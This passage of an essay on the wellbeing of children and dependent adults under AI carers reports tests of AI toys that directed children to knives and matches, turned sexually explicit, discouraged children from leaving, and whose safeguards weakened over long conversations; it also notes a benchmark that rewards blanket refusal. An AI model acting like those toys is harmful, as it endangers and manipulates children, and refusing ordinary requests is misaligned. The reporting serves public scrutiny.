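### Ranking lives by cognitive power

Some philosophers do rank lives, but usually by moral status (how much a being's interests count) rather than by how well the life is going. McMahan and Peter Singer compare people who have the most significant cognitive disabilities with animals of similar or greater cognitive ability. They point out that people treat these animals in ways they would never treat a human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that critics, including Eva Feder Kittay, find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive.

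Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, also objects to the standard behind the ranking. McMahan looks only at a being's own psychological capacities, but Kittay thinks relationships matter too, such as being somebody's daughter. She also holds that some convictions should survive any argument, such as that it would be terribly wrong to perform painful and dangerous experiments on a person who can neither consent nor benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with McMahan's view that even firm convictions need scrutiny, and with Singer's view that they carry no special weight.

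*Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* argues that Kittay's and McMahan's theories both need deeper convictions about who belongs among moral equals to support their conclusions. A baby whom nobody has claimed is a difficult case for Kittay's theory, because the baby has few relationships but needs protection more than most. Tom's carer doesn't have to resolve this dispute to look after him, since a chimpanzee's score on a memory test has no bearing on what would make his day go well.

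Low expectations can still affect care. In Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), Michael Bérubé, whose son Jamie has Down's syndrome, replies to Singer. For five years, he and Jamie had been discussing the film *Babe*, which introduced Jamie to the question of whether it is right to eat animals. A carer that had predicted from Jamie's diagnosis that he couldn't follow such a conversation would never have started one, and its prediction would have looked correct.

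Outsiders make similar mistakes about how well people's lives are going. Dresser notes that many people with new disabilities enjoy a higher quality of life than non-disabled people think they do. Even families underestimate the quality of life of their elderly relatives, Dresser reports, and parents of seriously ill children tend to do the same. But researchers find such gaps by asking the people concerned, and they can't ask Tom. The evidence is a good reason to distrust a stranger's low rating of his life, but it doesn't show what the right rating would be.

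### Hens and other animals

Nussbaum adapts the human list for animals by asking what a flourishing life is like for each species, so a hen should be able to scratch in the dirt, nest and live with other hens. This explains why a lack of language matters differently for a child and a chimpanzee. A girl without any language is cut off from much of human life, and her carers should do everything they can to give her one, but a chimpanzee can live a full chimpanzee life without learning signs from scientists.

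The hedonist alternative is simpler. Jeremy Bentham thought the important question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason. On this view, nesting is good for a hen only if she enjoys it or is distressed without it. The two theories would usually agree about a battery cage, but not if breeders produced a hen that was perfectly content to stand in one, because a hedonist would not think the cage was bad for her.

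That hen is in much the same position as a child in the experience machine, but intuitions about her are probably weaker. It is also less clear what counts as a typical life for an animal that people have bred for thousands of years. Hedonism seems more plausible for hens than for children, who can have friendships and projects that a hen cannot. Velleman's doubt about whether a cow's moments add up to a good life gives a carer another reason to focus on how an animal is doing from day to day.

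### How far can "will and preferences" reach?

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, has led to a different approach to people like Tom. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the treaty tells governments to stop appointing people to decide for disabled adults and to help those adults decide for themselves. In supported decision-making, a person might choose a trusted friend to explain a contract, or a bank might provide a sign language interpreter. Support should be available to people whose communication very few others understand. It should also build their skills and confidence so that they need less of it, much as Ana's father hopes to stop tying her shoes.

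The standard for support is the person's "will and preferences". If nobody can determine these after significant efforts, supporters should act on the best interpretation of them, not on the person's best interests. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substitute decision-making by three features joined by "and", which it later corrected to "or". A system now meets the definition if it has only one of these features, such as basing decisions on what others believe to be objectively best. Governments have been slow to comply. Material from the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the Committee's concern about the large numbers of disabled people still under guardianship in Finland.

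Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, asks how anyone can interpret preferences that nobody can determine. Part of the answer is that people always understand one another's particular wishes by drawing on what they know about the whole person. "Do whatever you like" can express trust from a boss and resignation from a patient. A sister who has known Tom for thirty years can interpret a turn of his head that would mean nothing to a new nurse.

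But interpreting someone can also change him. Suppose Tom goes quiet in the swimming pool, and his sister decides he likes it. She takes him every week, and a year later he laughs whenever he sees his towel. She may have been right from the start, or he may have come to like the pool because she acted on her interpretation. Skowron therefore thinks the standard should apply to how supporters interpret a person, not only to how accurate their interpretations are. Offering Tom a new activity may be an acceptable way to change what he wants, but wearing down his confidence is not.

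This works well for swimming but less well if Tom needs a risky heart operation. His love of music suggests that he would gain from living longer, but it is not evidence of how he would weigh a one in ten chance of dying under the anaesthetic. His sister also has to use her own view of what is good for him, whatever the law calls it. For someone with no discernible likes at all, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it makes no sense to reconstruct a point of view. An AI carer should be able to report that it has found no preference. If it always produced a "best interpretation", however faint the evidence, it would treat its developers' assumptions as Tom's will.

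The Committee does not apply the new standard to children. The Convention keeps their best interests as a primary consideration and gives weight to their views according to their age and maturity. The legal standard for Tom would therefore have changed when he turned eighteen, even though he himself had not changed.

### A judge whom the carer helps to make

Ana resembles Margo in some ways. Hirsch (2023) groups young children with people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, because some of them can express what is important to them without meeting the usual requirements for autonomy. A carer should listen to both for that reason. But Margo's directive is already written. Her carer might misread or hide it, but could not make her past wishes easier to satisfy. Ana's carer could make her adult preferences easier to satisfy, because they do not exist yet and the carer will influence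 what they are.

Carers influence other beings too, as Tom's swimming and the contented hen show, but a carer's influence on a child lasts into adulthood, when other people will have to defer to her choices. At thirty, Ana will be entitled to choose her work, her friends and perhaps how to bring up her own children. Nobody will be able to overrule her on the ground that a machine shaped her tastes when she was three. Whoever designed that machine will have influenced decisions that are rightly hers alone.

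If her upbringing was bad, she may also come to see that, complain about it and live differently, which Tom will probably never be able to do. His carer could be wrong about the pool for forty years without hearing a complaint, so his care needs outside checks for as long as he lives.

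## What do today's AI products for children aim at?

Ana's carer is invented, but toy makers already sell talking companions for children her age. Most are soft animals, dolls or small robots with a microphone and an internet connection. The toy sends what a child says to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and speaks the reply. Story apps, tutoring apps and general chatbots do much the same on a tablet or phone.

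Makers mostly advertise friendship and learning. Miko, a plastic robot with educational games, has the slogan "Built to be your new best friend" (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). Curio describes its cuddly toy Gabbo as "built for curiosity" (The Week, *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*). Friendship and curiosity both appear on philosophers' lists of what is good for children, so these slogans state positive aims. But a company can sell the feeling of having a friend without supplying one, as the experience machine would.

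Toy makers also want children to keep playing. Some toys have virtual currencies, paid content and subscriptions (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, 2026). When the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested AI toys in 2025, two of them sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, according to an excerpt from its report on FlowingData (2025). A company might build such a toy to get long sessions, or might end up with one simply by telling a language model to act like an affectionate friend.

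Researchers know more about teenagers' use of AI than about toddlers'. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a national study in which three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or encouragement to harm themselves. For younger children, much of the evidence comes from parents. In a survey by BSI, the British standards body, only 46 per cent of parents believed their child could tell a human from an AI system.

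### Adults talking to toys

TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear* reports that all three toys PIRG tested in 2025 told researchers where to find dangerous objects such as plastic bags, matches and knives. One of them, Miko 3, gave directions to matches and plastic bags on an account set to age five, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. Another, a teddy bear called Kumma that runs on an OpenAI model, explained how to light a match and gradually moved into sexually explicit conversation.

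PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a talking bunny from Alilo, discussed sex explicitly and helped the testers find hazards around the house (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then removed the toys from sale.

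In both years, safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. This is a particular problem for a toy that makes friends with children, because the better it keeps a child talking, the more time she spends with it when its safeguards are weakest.

A conversation with the robot Miko shows a different fault. A tester told Miko that she loved jumping and liked to jump from high things, including her bunk. When she asked where else she could jump from, Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and told her to be safe. It treated her liking for heights as a request to satisfy, as a carer would if it followed a child's preferences without any view of what is good for the child.

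British campaigners have found similar problems. The group Alliance 4 Children had an adult speak as a young child to a plush bunny that Amazon and eBay sold for children aged three and up. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the bunny gave sexual responses, including a suggestion that the child could consent to touching. The bunny also offered to clone a parent's voice. Campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Some of these toys may be safe, but parents have no good way to tell which.

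Few of these tests produced a failure rate. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), which tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 on accounts set to ages 6 to 13, comes closest. More than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). This rate comes from the testers' conversations, so the rate at home would be lower if the testers raised drugs and sex more often than children do.

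Even a low rate of harmful answers can be too high. Suppose a toy gives one harmful answer in every thousand, and a child hears a hundred answers a day. If the failures are independent, she has about a 10 per cent chance of hearing at least one harmful answer on any given day, and about a 95 per cent chance over a month.

### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Tests by adults can't show how small children respond to a toy. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with the AI toy Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project as the first systematic study of how such toys may influence development up to age five.

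Some children hugged and kissed the toy, Gabbo, and said they loved it. When one five-year-old said this, Gabbo replied with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and then changed the subject. It also struggled when several people joined in.

When another three-year-old said, "I'm sad," Gabbo misheard, told the child not to worry, described itself as "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. A hedonist would object to this too, because a carer that aims at a child's happiness has to notice when the child is unhappy. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may take their feelings to the toy instead of to an adult, and get comfort from neither.

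Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent wanted to buy Gabbo. The Cambridge team kept the study small to watch closely, which is a good way to find problems like these. But one play session can't show whether Gabbo taught anyone a new word, or whether a child who owned it for a year would play less with her brother. The researchers also didn't compare Gabbo with an ordinary teddy, which wouldn't have comforted the sad child either but wouldn't have changed the subject as Gabbo did.

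### What AI developers want for minors

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and be clear about what to expect. Most of these principles are meant to limit harm. Encouraging offline relationships is a positive aim, and it fits an objective list theory better than the view that a teenager's current wants determine what is good for her.

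Anthropic requires people who use its Claude app to be at least 18, but it lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lists users' long-term flourishing as an aim and accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. That test is sensible for an adult who relies on Claude to write code, but a three-year-old with an AI teddy bear can't reflect on whether she depends on it too much.

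Google began offering its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that parents manage. Google suggested using it for homework help and stories, but these uses don't show what the child should gain from them.

The companies that make the models therefore give the least guidance on the youngest children. OpenAI's principles start at age 13, yet da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT in March 2026. PIRG's researchers also built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes, and found that major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A toy maker can write its own instructions for small children, but this process doesn't require it to.

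Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, mostly have the same gap. *MinorBench* (2025) contains 299 prompts on subjects such as sex, danger and self-harm, and measures whether a model refuses them. A model that refused every request would get full marks, even though it couldn't tell a child a story. *SproutBench* (2025) goes further by including prompts for children up to six and covering risks such as emotional dependence. Across 47 models, the more interactive ones tended to be less age-appropriate. This is a useful warning to toy makers, but both benchmarks grade a model's text, so neither can show how hearing it affects a child.

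### New York, California and Britain

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November 2026. It covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, among other toys (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). Hochul said she signed it because some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*).

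*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), as passed by the Senate, forbids anyone to make, distribute or sell a toy with an AI companion. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day for each violation, and the state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. The ban starts on the ninetieth day after the bill becomes law, which is 22 February 2027 counting from the signing, so shops can still sell the toys this Christmas. Families may keep the toys they already own.

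California's governor signed a similar ban on 10 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers physical toys for children under 16 and expires on 1 January 2031. It gives no starting date, but toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, which is when a California law signed in 2026 would ordinarily take effect.

Californian law bans toys that contain a companion chatbot, defined as one that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over time. A voice assistant that answers questions but keeps no memory of the child is exempt, and so is a video game character that talks only about the game. The law therefore forbids what Miko's slogan promises. One could defend the ban by saying that a false friendship is bad for a child even if she enjoys it. A hedonist could also defend it by arguing that such friendships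 make children lonelier later, but would need evidence that they do.

Both states have also passed laws on chatbots that are not toys. California's law requires operators to assess the risks to children, submit to independent child safety audits and set default limits on how long a child can chat (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

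*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that New York's chatbot law, which Hochul signed on 28 October, makes companies block harmful features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend. An earlier print of the bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery and encouraging a child to keep secrets.

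Some items on that list would be odd rules for a carer. One forbids unprompted questions about the child's feelings, and another forbids using anything personal the child revealed more than 12 hours earlier. A carer that obeyed them could not ask Ana why she was so quiet, or bring up at breakfast that she had been frightened of the dark. These are reasonable limits on a company that wants to keep a teenager talking, but they would also stop a machine from doing some of what a good carer does. The legislators who wrote them were evidently not thinking of machines that look after people.

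Britain has no such ban. On 20 November 2026, campaigners delivered a letter from 52 MPs and peers to Downing Street, asking the Business Secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until they are proven safe. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) also reports the campaign group Set@16's claim that the bunny was off sale for only about 48 hours. The letter puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but "safe" is a lower standard than "good for children", because a toy can be harmless without benefiting a child.

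UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, sets a higher standard. Its requirements include support for children's best interests, development and wellbeing. Governments and companies don't have to follow the guidance, and it leaves them to decide what wellbeing means.

The table compares these aims. The last column gives the account of wellbeing that best fits each aim, though those who set the aim would not always accept that account.

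| Product or rule | Main aim or prohibition | Positive aim for children? | Closest account of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miko's slogan | A best friend | Yes | Objective goods, or happiness if the feeling of friendship is enough |
| Gabbo's slogan | Curiosity | Yes | Objective goods |
| OpenAI's principles for teenagers | Safety first, with support from people offline | Partly | Objective goods |
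| Anthropic's constitution | Flourishing, and reliance that users would endorse | Not for small children | Informed preferences and objective goods |
| Gemini for under-13s | Homework help and stories | Only as uses | None in particular |
| *MinorBench* | Refusing harmful requests | No | Any account on which harm is bad |
| Toy bans in New York and California | No companion chatbots in toys | No | Objective goods, if false friendship is bad in itself |
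| New York's chatbot law | No pretended friendship | No | The same |
| California's chatbot law | Time limits, audits and alerts | No | Any account on which harm is bad |
| UNICEF's guidance | Development and wellbeing | Yes | Left open |

Laws that only forbid harms are easier to agree on. People who disagree about whether friendship is good in itself can still agree that a toy shouldn't tell a five-year-old where to find matches. But a toy can follow all these laws and still waste a child's time.

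### Ban the toys or supervise them?

Supporters of a ban argue that companies should not test an unproven product on small children. Steve Padilla, who wrote California's law, says it "hits the pause button" while legislators work out proper protections (California State Senate, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*). Consumer advocates want other states to follow (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026).

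Better filters would not remove all concerns about AI toys. The children's group Fairplay fears that the toys will displace "key learning activities" (The National, 2025), and the New York sponsor's press release cites a figure that 63 per cent of parents expect them to reduce other kinds of play. Parents' expectations are weak evidence of what will happen. But if they are right, a polite toy could harm a child's friendships more than a rude one, because her parents would be more likely to let her keep it.

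Hinduja thinks a ban is the wrong remedy. After PIRG exposed Kumma, its maker withdrew it and audited its safety, and OpenAI suspended the developer. When the bear came back, it no longer explained how to start fires or talked about sex. Hinduja also argues that a ban gives companies no reason to invest in safety, because it treats a toy with good parental controls the same as one with none. Children would still have chatbots on phones and tablets, often with less oversight. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) adds that a ban would deny children technology that might benefit them. PIRG itself accepts that chatbots could offer children personal support with learning.

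The Kumma example is less reassuring than it was when Hinduja wrote about it in August. Three months later, PIRG found two more toys with similar faults. Public tests can get toys fixed one at a time, but somebody has to buy each new toy and talk to it long enough to find the faults, and a child may find them first. Hinduja's case for enforceable standards is stronger, since standards would apply before a toy went on sale.

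The other alternative is supervision. The Cambridge researchers advise parents to keep AI toys in shared rooms, play alongside their children and talk about what the toy says. This would have helped the sad three-year-old, because an adult would have heard the conversation. It also makes the toy much less convenient, since the parent could spend the same time reading to the child. According to SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*, none of the toys in PIRG's 2025 tests let parents limit how long a child used them. Parents who left the room therefore had to rely on the toy to end the conversation.

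For children under five, the case for a temporary ban seems stronger than the case against it. They are the least able to notice when a toy is wrong, and they lose little because they have other toys and other people to talk to. The case is weaker for 14-year-olds, whom California's ban also covers, because they can understand that a robot is a machine and probably have chatbots on their phones anyway.

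A pause is useful only if someone learns from it, and Hinduja fears that legislators will know no more when a ban ends than when it began. That fear is quite realistic in New York. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026) records that the original bill ordered an interagency study of the toys' educational value, their risks to development and how well parental controls work. The sponsor's press release in June still described such a study, but the text that the Senate passed does not provide for one. It also makes no exception for research, and its ban on distributing the toys might apply to a scientist who lent them to families.

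### What would count as a benefit?

A good study would randomly assign families to get either an AI toy or the same toy with the chatbot switched off. It would need roughly 250 children in each group, far more than 14, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. That is about the size of the differences in the Canadian study of calming with screens.

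They would also have to decide what to measure, and each account of wellbeing requires different evidence. Minutes of use would be the easiest to measure because the toy records them, but a child can spend hours with something that doesn't benefit her.

| Account | Evidence that the toy helps | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | She is happier over the whole day, including when the toy is away | She smiles while playing with it and cries when it stops |
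| Later preferences | As an adult, she is glad she had it and would have regretted going without | The toy shaped the tastes by which she judges it |
| Objective goods | She plays more, or better, with other people | She says the toy is her best friend |
| Capabilities | She can tell a story or settle a quarrel without it | She does these things only when it prompts her |

Testing the second row would take about fifteen years, which is too long for any regulator to wait. Researchers could get a first answer on the other rows within a year if they took the toy away before testing what the child could do, as was done with the chatbots in the tutoring trials.

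The answers might not agree. After a year, the children with talking bears might know more words and be a little happier, but spend half an hour less each day with their siblings. A toy maker would probably advertise the larger vocabulary, while Fairplay would point to the lost time with siblings.

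## How should the choice be made when the theories disagree?

Family courts have long had to settle disagreements like this. When separated parents want different things for their child, a judge has to decide, even though philosophers have not agreed on what wellbeing is.

Suppose Ana's parents separate. Her mother wants to raise her under Play and her father under Training, and each asks the court for custody.

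### The best interests of the child

The judge would normally decide by Ana's best interests, the legal standard courts and officials use to decide for a child or an incapable adult. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013) explains that these interests carry more weight than ordinary considerations, but that other people's rights can occasionally prevail. In adoption, the child's best interests are "the paramount consideration", meaning they decide the matter.

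Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to express their views, which count for more as they mature. Article 5 concerns their evolving capacities, and the Committee on the Rights of the Child expects parents to move from direction to reminders and advice as a child learns more, and later to discussion between equals. Babies have the same right as older children to have their interests assessed, though somebody else may have to speak for them.

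The Committee lists seven elements to consider: the child's views, her identity, her family ties, her care and safety, any special vulnerability, her health and her education. It does not rank them, and decision-makers may add others. Happiness and play are not separate elements, although the Committee mentions "joyful activities" under education.

In England and Wales, the *Children Act 1989* makes the child's welfare paramount whenever a court decides a question about her upbringing. In a dispute like the one over Ana, the judge must consider seven things:

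- her wishes and feelings, in the light of her age and understanding
- her physical, emotional and educational needs
- the likely effect of a change in her circumstances
- her age, sex, background and other relevant characteristics
- any harm she has suffered or is at risk of suffering
- how capable her parents are of meeting her needs
- the powers that the court has

The judge must also make no order unless an order would be better for the child than none. According to Child Law Advice's *The Welfare Checklist*, both courts and other professionals use the list.

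The checklist would stop a judge from forgetting something important, such as how Ana would cope with leaving her nursery. But her mother could say that Play meets her emotional needs, her father could say that Training meets her educational ones, and the Act does not specify how much each need counts.

### Predictions and values that judges lack

In *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975), the American legal scholar Robert Mnookin argued that the best interests standard is indeterminate. A judge can apply it conscientiously and still have no firm basis for choosing one home over the other.

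Mnookin treated the judge's task as a problem of rational choice. For each home, the judge would have to list what might happen to the child, estimate how likely each outcome is, and give each outcome a value. The better home would be the one with the higher expected value.

Suppose that life with her mother would be worth 7 to Ana. With her father, she has a chance *p* of becoming a contented musician, which is worth 9, and otherwise she has an unhappy childhood and gives up the violin, which is worth 4. Her father's home is better if

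9*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 7, which means *p* > 0.6

No psychologist can tell the judge whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.7. Even if one could, the choice would still depend on what a musician's life is worth. A judge who valued it at 10 would choose the father if *p* were above 0.5, and one who valued it at 8 would do so only if it were above 0.75.

In *Child Custody Revisited*, Mnookin (2014) stood by both parts of this argument. Psychologists still cannot reliably predict how different homes will affect a particular child in the long run, though some testify as if they could. Many American states have added lists of factors, but these cover almost everything that might matter and leave the judge to decide how much each one counts. Mnookin suspects that judges often follow their gut feelings about the parents. If so, two children in the same position may get different results, and nobody can challenge the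 real reasons.

Mnookin calls a case easy if one home exposes the child to a serious risk of harm in the near future and the other is safe and familiar. People who disagree about the best life for a child can still agree that she should not live with someone who beats her.

In disputes between parents, Mnookin would replace the best-interests standard with a rule that divides the child's time roughly as the parents divided her care before they separated. A court can establish who used to get Ana up and put her to bed without predicting what her adult life will be like. Duke Law's *Abstracts and Papers* describes related research concluding that decisions will remain subjective and inconsistent without an explicit priority for past caretaking. For an AI carer, the rule would have the same fault as the unanimity rule, because the carer would have to keep whatever routine it found.

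### When tossing a coin is better

In *Taming Chance*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1987) drew a more radical conclusion from the limits of prediction, arguing that lotteries make sense when people have no good reason to prefer one option to another. He thought people resist lotteries because they dislike admitting that they have no such reason, and so "prefer the rituals of reason". A colleague's suggestion that courts might settle custody disputes by tossing a coin prompted much of this work.

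In *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, an interview with Guénard and Landemore (2008), Elster explained that finding the better parent in a custody dispute takes a long time and makes the parents hate each other, which hurts the child. He thought tossing a coin at the start would have been wiser in a great many cases.

Some invented figures show when he would be right. Suppose one home would be better for Ana by 1 point a year for 15 years, 15 points in total. A coin toss would pick the better home half the time. If a long investigation would pick it 60 per cent of the time, the expected gain is a tenth of 15, or 1.5 points. If the investigation also brings two years of hostility that make her life worse by 1 point a year, she loses 2 points, so the coin toss is better. But if the difference between the homes is 5 points a year, the expected gain is 7.5 points, which outweighs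 the 2 she loses, and the judge should investigate.

Elster also recalled a man who phoned a radio programme to say that he and his wife had lost a lottery for the chance to adopt. They had found this easier to bear than a judgement that they would be bad parents. The interviewers suggested that losing a child one already has would hurt far more, and Elster agreed.

The case for tossing a coin is weaker for an AI carer, because it can try a routine for a month and watch the child without a lawsuit. A random draw could still be sensible between two good nurseries. If many families agreed to a draw, researchers could also compare the results, which would give later families better reasons for their choice than the first families had.

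### Parents need not choose the best

Courts do not usually ask whether a child would be better off with another family. Mnookin quotes a 2013 dissent in which the American judge Antonin Scalia observed that some children would be, but that their parents still have a right to raise them. Most parental decisions never reach a court. Mnookin therefore separates private disputes, in which a judge must choose between two parents, from child protection, in which the state enforces minimum standards. In child protection, he thinks, a vague best interests standard gives social workers and judges too much freedom to remove children.

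The American paediatrician Douglas Diekema proposed a harm threshold for similar decisions in medicine. He argued that the state should override parents who refuse treatment only if the refusal puts their child at significant risk of serious harm. The state should also have good evidence that the treatment works and no less intrusive way to prevent the harm. A father who refuses antibiotics for his daughter's meningitis is well past this threshold, but one who chooses the second-best treatment for her eczema hasn't reached it.

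Parents have discretion to make decisions that fall short of the best, as long as they aren't seriously harmful. They know their child better than officials do, they have other children to think about, and an investigation can itself do harm. The main difficulty is that small harms can add up. One afternoon of Soothing would not justify a call to social services, and perhaps one year would not either, but fifteen years might leave Ana with few friends and little patience.

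A harm threshold determines when outsiders may override parents, but not what the parents should aim at. A mother who tried only to avoid serious harm would be a poor mother, and an AI carer would be just as poor if its developer gave it only that aim.

### Who may set the carer's target?

Ana's parents are the obvious people to choose, since somebody has to decide, and they love her and live with the results. Buss (2014), in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*, presents parents' constitutional rights as an unexpected remedy for the indeterminacy that Mnookin described. If Ana's parents may decide, no judge has to work out what is best for her. But parents can want things for themselves, such as a quiet evening or a famous daughter. An AI carer would let them pursue those wishes far more persistently than they could alone, because it could supervise violin practice without getting tired.

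The state can protect children from their own parents, and a democratic government answers to voters for how it does so. But the state is remote from any particular child. The Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that governments have used "best interests" to justify racist policies. Laukkonen and colleagues, in their proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, describe Chinese rules that require generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values. A government that set the whole target for every AI carer would have unusual power over what the next generation believes.

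Developers understand the system, and they must choose something, because most parents would presumably leave the default settings alone. Mnookin's research on divorce suggests how much a background rule can matter. Judges decided only 14 of the 933 Californian cases he studied with Eleanor Maccoby, and the other parents reached agreements knowing what a court might do. But nobody elected the developers, and a company may earn more from a child who depends on its product.

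In its guidance on the Convention, the Committee does not expect parents to carry out a formal assessment for everyday decisions such as bedtime, but it does expect governments to carry one out before adopting a policy that affects children. It also wants private companies to take children's best interests into account. A developer's rule about bedtime videos looks like a parent's everyday decision, but it could affect a million children at once, so it needs the kind of assessment that a policy gets.

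Ana has the strongest claim, since it is her life, but at three she can exercise it only in small matters. By ten she should be able to object to a routine and get an answer. The Committee requires officials who go against a child's views to explain why, and an AI carer could do the same. But the carer will have helped form her views, so she also needs adults and friends it did not choose.

The most reasonable arrangement divides the decision. The state sets minimum standards that no parent or company may lower, and parents choose among the many acceptable ways to bring up a child. Developers publish their defaults and the reasons for them. Ana gradually takes over her parents' choices. This leaves parents with a lot of power, but they already have it, and the alternatives would mostly give it to people who have never met her.

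### Three ways to act under moral uncertainty

Whoever sets the target may still be unsure which theory of wellbeing is true. The next table collects the invented scores from the sections on happiness, later wants and children's goods. Soothing had no score in those sections for objective goods or friendship, so the table adds a score of 4.8 for objective goods and 2 for friendship. The objective goods row weights childhood and adult years equally.

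| Measure or method | Soothing | Play | Training | Routine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness up to 18 | 9 | 7 | 4 | Soothing |
| Later wants, averaged over three possible adults | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Play or Training |
| Objective goods over her whole life | 4.8 | 7.8 | 8.0 | Training |
| Friendship in childhood | 2 | 5 | 1 | Play |
| Weighting happiness, later wants and objective goods equally | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | Play |
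| Requiring at least 5 from each of those three | Fails | Passes | Fails | Play |
| Requiring at least 3 for friendship | Fails | Passes | Fails | Play |

One method is to weight each theory by credence, or how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true. With a credence of a third in each of the three theories, Play scores highest, even though it is not the outright best option under any of them. Soothing would overtake Play only if the credence in hedonism rose above about 52 per cent, with the rest divided equally between the other two theories. Training beats Play by 0.2 on objective goods but loses by 3 on happiness, so a developer would have to consider the objective list theory more than 15 times as likely as hedonism to choose Training over Play.

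This method uses all the information, but it assumes that a point of happiness and a point of objective goods are worth the same. Suppose the developer instead rescales each theory's scores so that its worst routine gets 0 and its best gets 10. Soothing then averages 3.3, Play 8.5 and Training 6.7. Play still wins, but Training has moved ahead of Soothing, although neither the theories nor the developer's credence in them has changed. One extreme theory can also dominate the result. If a developer had 2 per cent credence in a theory on which a great violinist's life is worth 1,000 points, that theory alone would add 20 points to a routine certain to produce a great violinist.

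A more cautious method is to choose an option that is acceptable under every theory. Each theory's defenders need only judge what they could accept, without credences or a common scale. With the table's threshold of 5, only Play passes. At 4 all three routines would pass, and at 6 none would. The method also gives every theory a veto, so somebody has to decide which theories should have one. A relative who thinks that enjoyment spoils children could block every routine except Training.

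Floors, like Nussbaum's thresholds, protect particular goods rather than theories. A floor of 3 for friendship rules out Training. People can agree on a floor for different reasons. A hedonist may want Ana to have friends because lonely children are unhappy, and a capability theorist may want it because she will need to know how to make friends. But floors are rigid. A carer would have to give up any amount of music to raise friendship from 2.9 to 3, and then would have no reason to raise it further.

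All three methods choose Play here, but their agreement is weaker support for Play than it seems, because the scores are invented and Play never comes last in any row. The table still illustrates that, under uncertainty, a routine that does fairly well on every theory is safer than one that depends on a single theory being right. Hedonists may prefer Play anyway if they count her whole life.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child also recommends favoring decisions that can be revised as the child develops. A girl brought up under Play can still take up the violin seriously at six, but nobody can give a ten-year-old back the early friendships she missed under Training. But waiting can close options too. If soloists really have to start at three, Play is also partly irreversible.

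### A target in layers

A developer could combine these methods by setting minimum standards for what matters most and letting families weigh competing considerations once those standards are met. One candidate target has six aims, in order of priority.

| Aim | Ana at three | Ana at fifteen |
|---|---|---|
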